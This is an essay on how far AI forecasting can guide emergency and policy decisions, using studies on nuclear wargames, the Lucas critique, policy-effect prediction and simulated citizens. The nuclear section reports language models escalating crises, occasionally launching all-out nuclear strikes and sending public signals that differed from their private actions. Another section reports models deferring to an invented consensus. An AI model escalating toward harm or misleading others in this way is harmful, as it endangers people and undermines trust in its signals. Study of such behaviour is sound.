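AI may not need to match human superforecasters to be useful in an emergency. A superforecaster forecast can take a week and cost over $10,000, while one AI company offers forecasts in ten minutes for a few dollars. If cases double every three days, an outbreak grows fivefold in a week. An official who needs a number this afternoon can't wait for superforecasters, so the relevant comparison is between the AI and the staff on hand.

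However, tournament questions are better charted than they look. Each event is new, but many similar events have happened before, and the outcome is unambiguous and known within months. Developers can also test a system as often as they like by giving it only the news up to some past date and checking its forecasts against what happened next.

Forecasts of AI progress show how forecasting can fail when conditions change faster. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, within the year. OpenAI published its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September. One missed forecast is weak evidence, but Astral Codex Ten notes that forecasters have underestimated AI year after year. This may be because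 they start from how often something happened in the past and adjust only slightly. People and AI systems made the same mistake here, so handing these forecasts to AI would have made little difference.

### Nuclear crises without a right answer

There are hardly any past nuclear crises to practise on. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides moved at once. Each side assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one and disclosed the change only to the side whose action it had replaced.

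The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and all-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Behaviour also depended heavily on whether a game had a deadline. Against the other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and three-quarters of those with one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline and a third of those with one. An official who had tried GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it passive, and would have been surprised by its behaviour in a crisis with one. Each of these win rates comes from fewer than a dozen games, so the exact figures are unreliable.

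Nobody can tell whether the escalations were errors without knowing what would have happened after different moves. Nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war, and nobody can rerun the crises they survived. Winning doesn't show that a move was right, because a model can win the game with a strike that no government should launch. On every turn, Payne could check whether a model had predicted its opponent's move, but the opponent was another language model, which may respond to threats differently from a president. The models may also have played as they would in a strategy game, where players seldom win by backing down. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) likewise evaluates what models tend to do in nuclear scenarios.

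Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. This is a reason for caution about using such models, but it doesn't show how often they are wrong, because the experts had never managed a war between those countries either.

Real leaders do have a record, but a short one. Suppose they had come through ten comparable crises without nuclear war. Even if the chance of war had been 26% each time, they would have had a 5% chance of avoiding it in all ten, so ten successes can't rule out a risk that high. Even a system that matched human judgement exactly might therefore be much more dangerous than the record suggests.

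### When people respond to the rule

Economic policy leaves far more records than nuclear crises do, but a new policy can make those records misleading. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the way governments used statistical models to compare policies. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* summarises his objection that the standard method changed the policy rule without letting people's expectations respond.

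Suppose that in some country

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

with everything in percent. Workers agree wages in advance, so when prices rise more than they expected, labour becomes cheap and firms hire. For decades inflation has varied around 2%, and everyone has expected 2%. An economist who studies the records finds that

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation.

The formula fits every year perfectly. Expectations don't appear in it because they never changed. The government wants to cut unemployment to 3%, and the formula implies that 6% inflation will achieve that.

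| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment according to the formula | Actual unemployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the change | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| First year of the policy | 6% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Later years | 6% | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| First year after the government gives up | 2% | 6% | 5% | 7% |

In the first year the policy works exactly as predicted, so the early feedback is quick and clear but misleading. Workers then come to expect 6% inflation and ask for wages to match, and the country returns to its old unemployment rate with three times the inflation it had before. Ending the policy pushes unemployment to 7% until expectations fall again.

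More data from the old period would not have helped. A million observations would give a very precise estimate of the 0.5, but none would come from a year in which people expected 6%. A capable system could look at countries that had lived with high inflation, or reason from theory that workers would catch on. Any language model trained on economics texts can describe Lucas's objection, but it is much harder to work out how fast expectations will move in this country, under this government.

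The critique applies equally to human advisers, since Lucas was writing about their models. It also doesn't imply that forecasts of a new policy's effects always fail. Some Keynesian economists tested for such shifts in behaviour and concluded that the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s mostly had other causes.

### Policies whose effects are already known

After a nursery began fining parents for collecting their children late, parents came late more often. The fine had replaced a moral obligation with a price. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) asked four language models about the effects of 40 policies with published results, including this one.

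When the models had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, they were right 69% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing. Overall accuracy ranged from 52% for GPT-4.1 to 94% for the newer GPT-5.2. On the nursery fines, the models were right 39% of the time. They did about equally well on obvious and counter-intuitive cases in these three-way questions, although he stresses that models struggle with counter-intuitive results. There was a clearer difference when models were asked to reason step by step, which helped only half as much on the counter-intuitive cases.

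Asking each question ten times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive three-way questions only from 69% to 72%, because the models tended to repeat the same mistake. When the prompt mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had had no effect, accuracy on the same questions fell to 42%, from 70% with a plain question. Advisers often reach a consensus long before they have results, so a system that defers to it is least useful when a policy is new.

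GPT-5.2's score is impressive, but He chose studies prominent enough to be in the models' training data, so it may have memorised the results. Accuracy didn't rise with the number of citations, which counts against simple memorisation, though every study in the set was fairly well known. He didn't compare the models with economists who had to answer without looking up the studies.

### Predicting experiments before they appear

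Experiments are a better test if their results were unpublished when developers trained the model. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. They predicted each effect by subtracting one group's simulated answers from another's. The predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell in exact proportion. This matched or beat the human forecasters.

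The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, reports accuracy similar to that of pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't explain the result. The correlation was lower on a second collection of 15 very large studies, where GPT-4 did about as well as pooled forecasts from experts.

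Predictions can correlate highly with real effects even if they are all wrong by the same factor. Bickley, an economist who commented on the study, notes that the predicted effects were about twice the real ones. Suppose a government will pay up to $100 for each extra vaccination. The model predicts that a $30 million campaign in a country of 10 million people will raise vaccination by 4 percentage points, which comes to $75 per extra vaccination. If the real effect is 2 points, the cost is $150, which is more than the government was willing to pay, even if it picked the best campaign available. The government could halve the predictions, but researchers know to do this only because they ran the experiments. Combining GPT-4's predictions with human ones was more accurate than using either alone, which is a reason to keep people involved even where AI predicts as well as they do.

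Kolluri, Wu and colleagues later extended the method in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. They trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, which improved predictions for studies the models had never seen. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) cites evidence that models can also predict the results of economic field experiments, though less accurately where gender, ethnicity or social norms matter.

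These results show that a model can predict responses to a message nobody has sent before. Predicting the effects of a new policy also requires predicting how people will adapt to it, which these experiments can't test because survey respondents read a text and answer within minutes. In the inflation example, a system with this skill might predict the first year perfectly and recommend the policy without foreseeing how people would adapt later.

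### Simulated citizens

Researchers have tried to account for how people adapt to a policy by simulating a whole society. *LLM Economist* (2025) fills an artificial economy with language-model citizens who respond to each tax rate, so changing the rate also changes which rate is best. The citizens also vote on who sets taxes, and the paper claims this mitigates the Lucas critique.

A simulation can predict the effects of an untried policy only if simulated people adapt as real ones would. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that simulated people care less about losses than real people do and discount the future more heavily. Suppose a pension scheme offers $100 in ten years for $50 today. A real worker who discounts the future by 5% a year values the offer at $61 and joins. A simulated worker who discounts it by 10% a year values the offer at $39 and stays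 out. The simulation would then predict that nobody joins a scheme that real workers would join. A researcher at Stanford University (2025) adds that simulated subjects do not generalise well to new settings, which they must do to predict how people would respond to an untried policy.

Models trained on real behaviour avoid some of these distortions. *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?* (2026) describes one that predicts whether Chinese workers without regular employment will enrol in a pension. Experts preferred its reasoning to that of the other models they rated. But it was trained on behaviour under China's existing rules, and the paper leaves systematic tests of alternative rules to future work.

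*No Note Is an Island* (2026) comes closer. It gives models and 12 human forecasters the text of five rule changes on the social network Weibo, along with data from before each change. Both predict whether four kinds of activity will rise, fall or stay stable over the first two weeks and over the second and third months. The second window leaves users some time to adapt. But Weibo can count posts every day, and five changes on one platform are too few to show much about how well the models or the forecasters would predict the effects of a new tax.

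### What would happen otherwise

Tournament forecasters usually predict what will happen, but a minister needs to know how a decision would change the outcome. An accurate forecast can mislead the minister about that effect.

In a hypothetical group of 100 cities with outbreaks, closing schools cuts deaths by a fifth in every city, but cities with severe outbreaks are more likely to close them.

| | Deaths per 100,000, schools open | Deaths per 100,000, schools closed |
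| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe outbreak | 100 (10 cities) | 80 (40 cities) |
| Mild outbreak | 20 (40 cities) | 16 (10 cities) |
| Average over all cities | 36 | 67 |

A perfect forecaster who knows only whether a city will close its schools should predict 67 deaths per 100,000 if the city closes them and 36 if it doesn't. A mayor who mistook this gap for the effect of closing schools would keep them open, and more people would die.

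Comparing cities with equally severe outbreaks corrects for this, as case-mix adjustment does when comparing surgeons. In practice many conditions matter at once, and Astral Codex Ten points out that ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which would exhaust a human team but take an AI system little effort. At least one company tries something like this. It is hard to find out whether it works, since nobody sees what the same city would have suffered under the other policy.

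The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. This provides the missing comparison, though in a world with known rules. When the institute tried conditional questions in about 2025, the AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted by Astral Codex Ten in late 2026 thought AI had probably improved but was still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

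### What governments ask of AI

The evidence that governments already let AI make such decisions is weak. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government. Payne writes that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are exploring how AI could support human judgement in a crisis. Buying forecasts and exploring uses for AI are both far from letting it make the decision.

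The difference between advice and a decision shrinks when time is short. An official with a month can ask other experts, run a small trial or wait for the first results, but one with only an hour must either follow the system's advice or ignore it. A good record on forecasting tournament questions would be a strong reason to follow it. But that record would come from events whose outcomes were known within months, while the decision might concern a quarantine that no country had tried.
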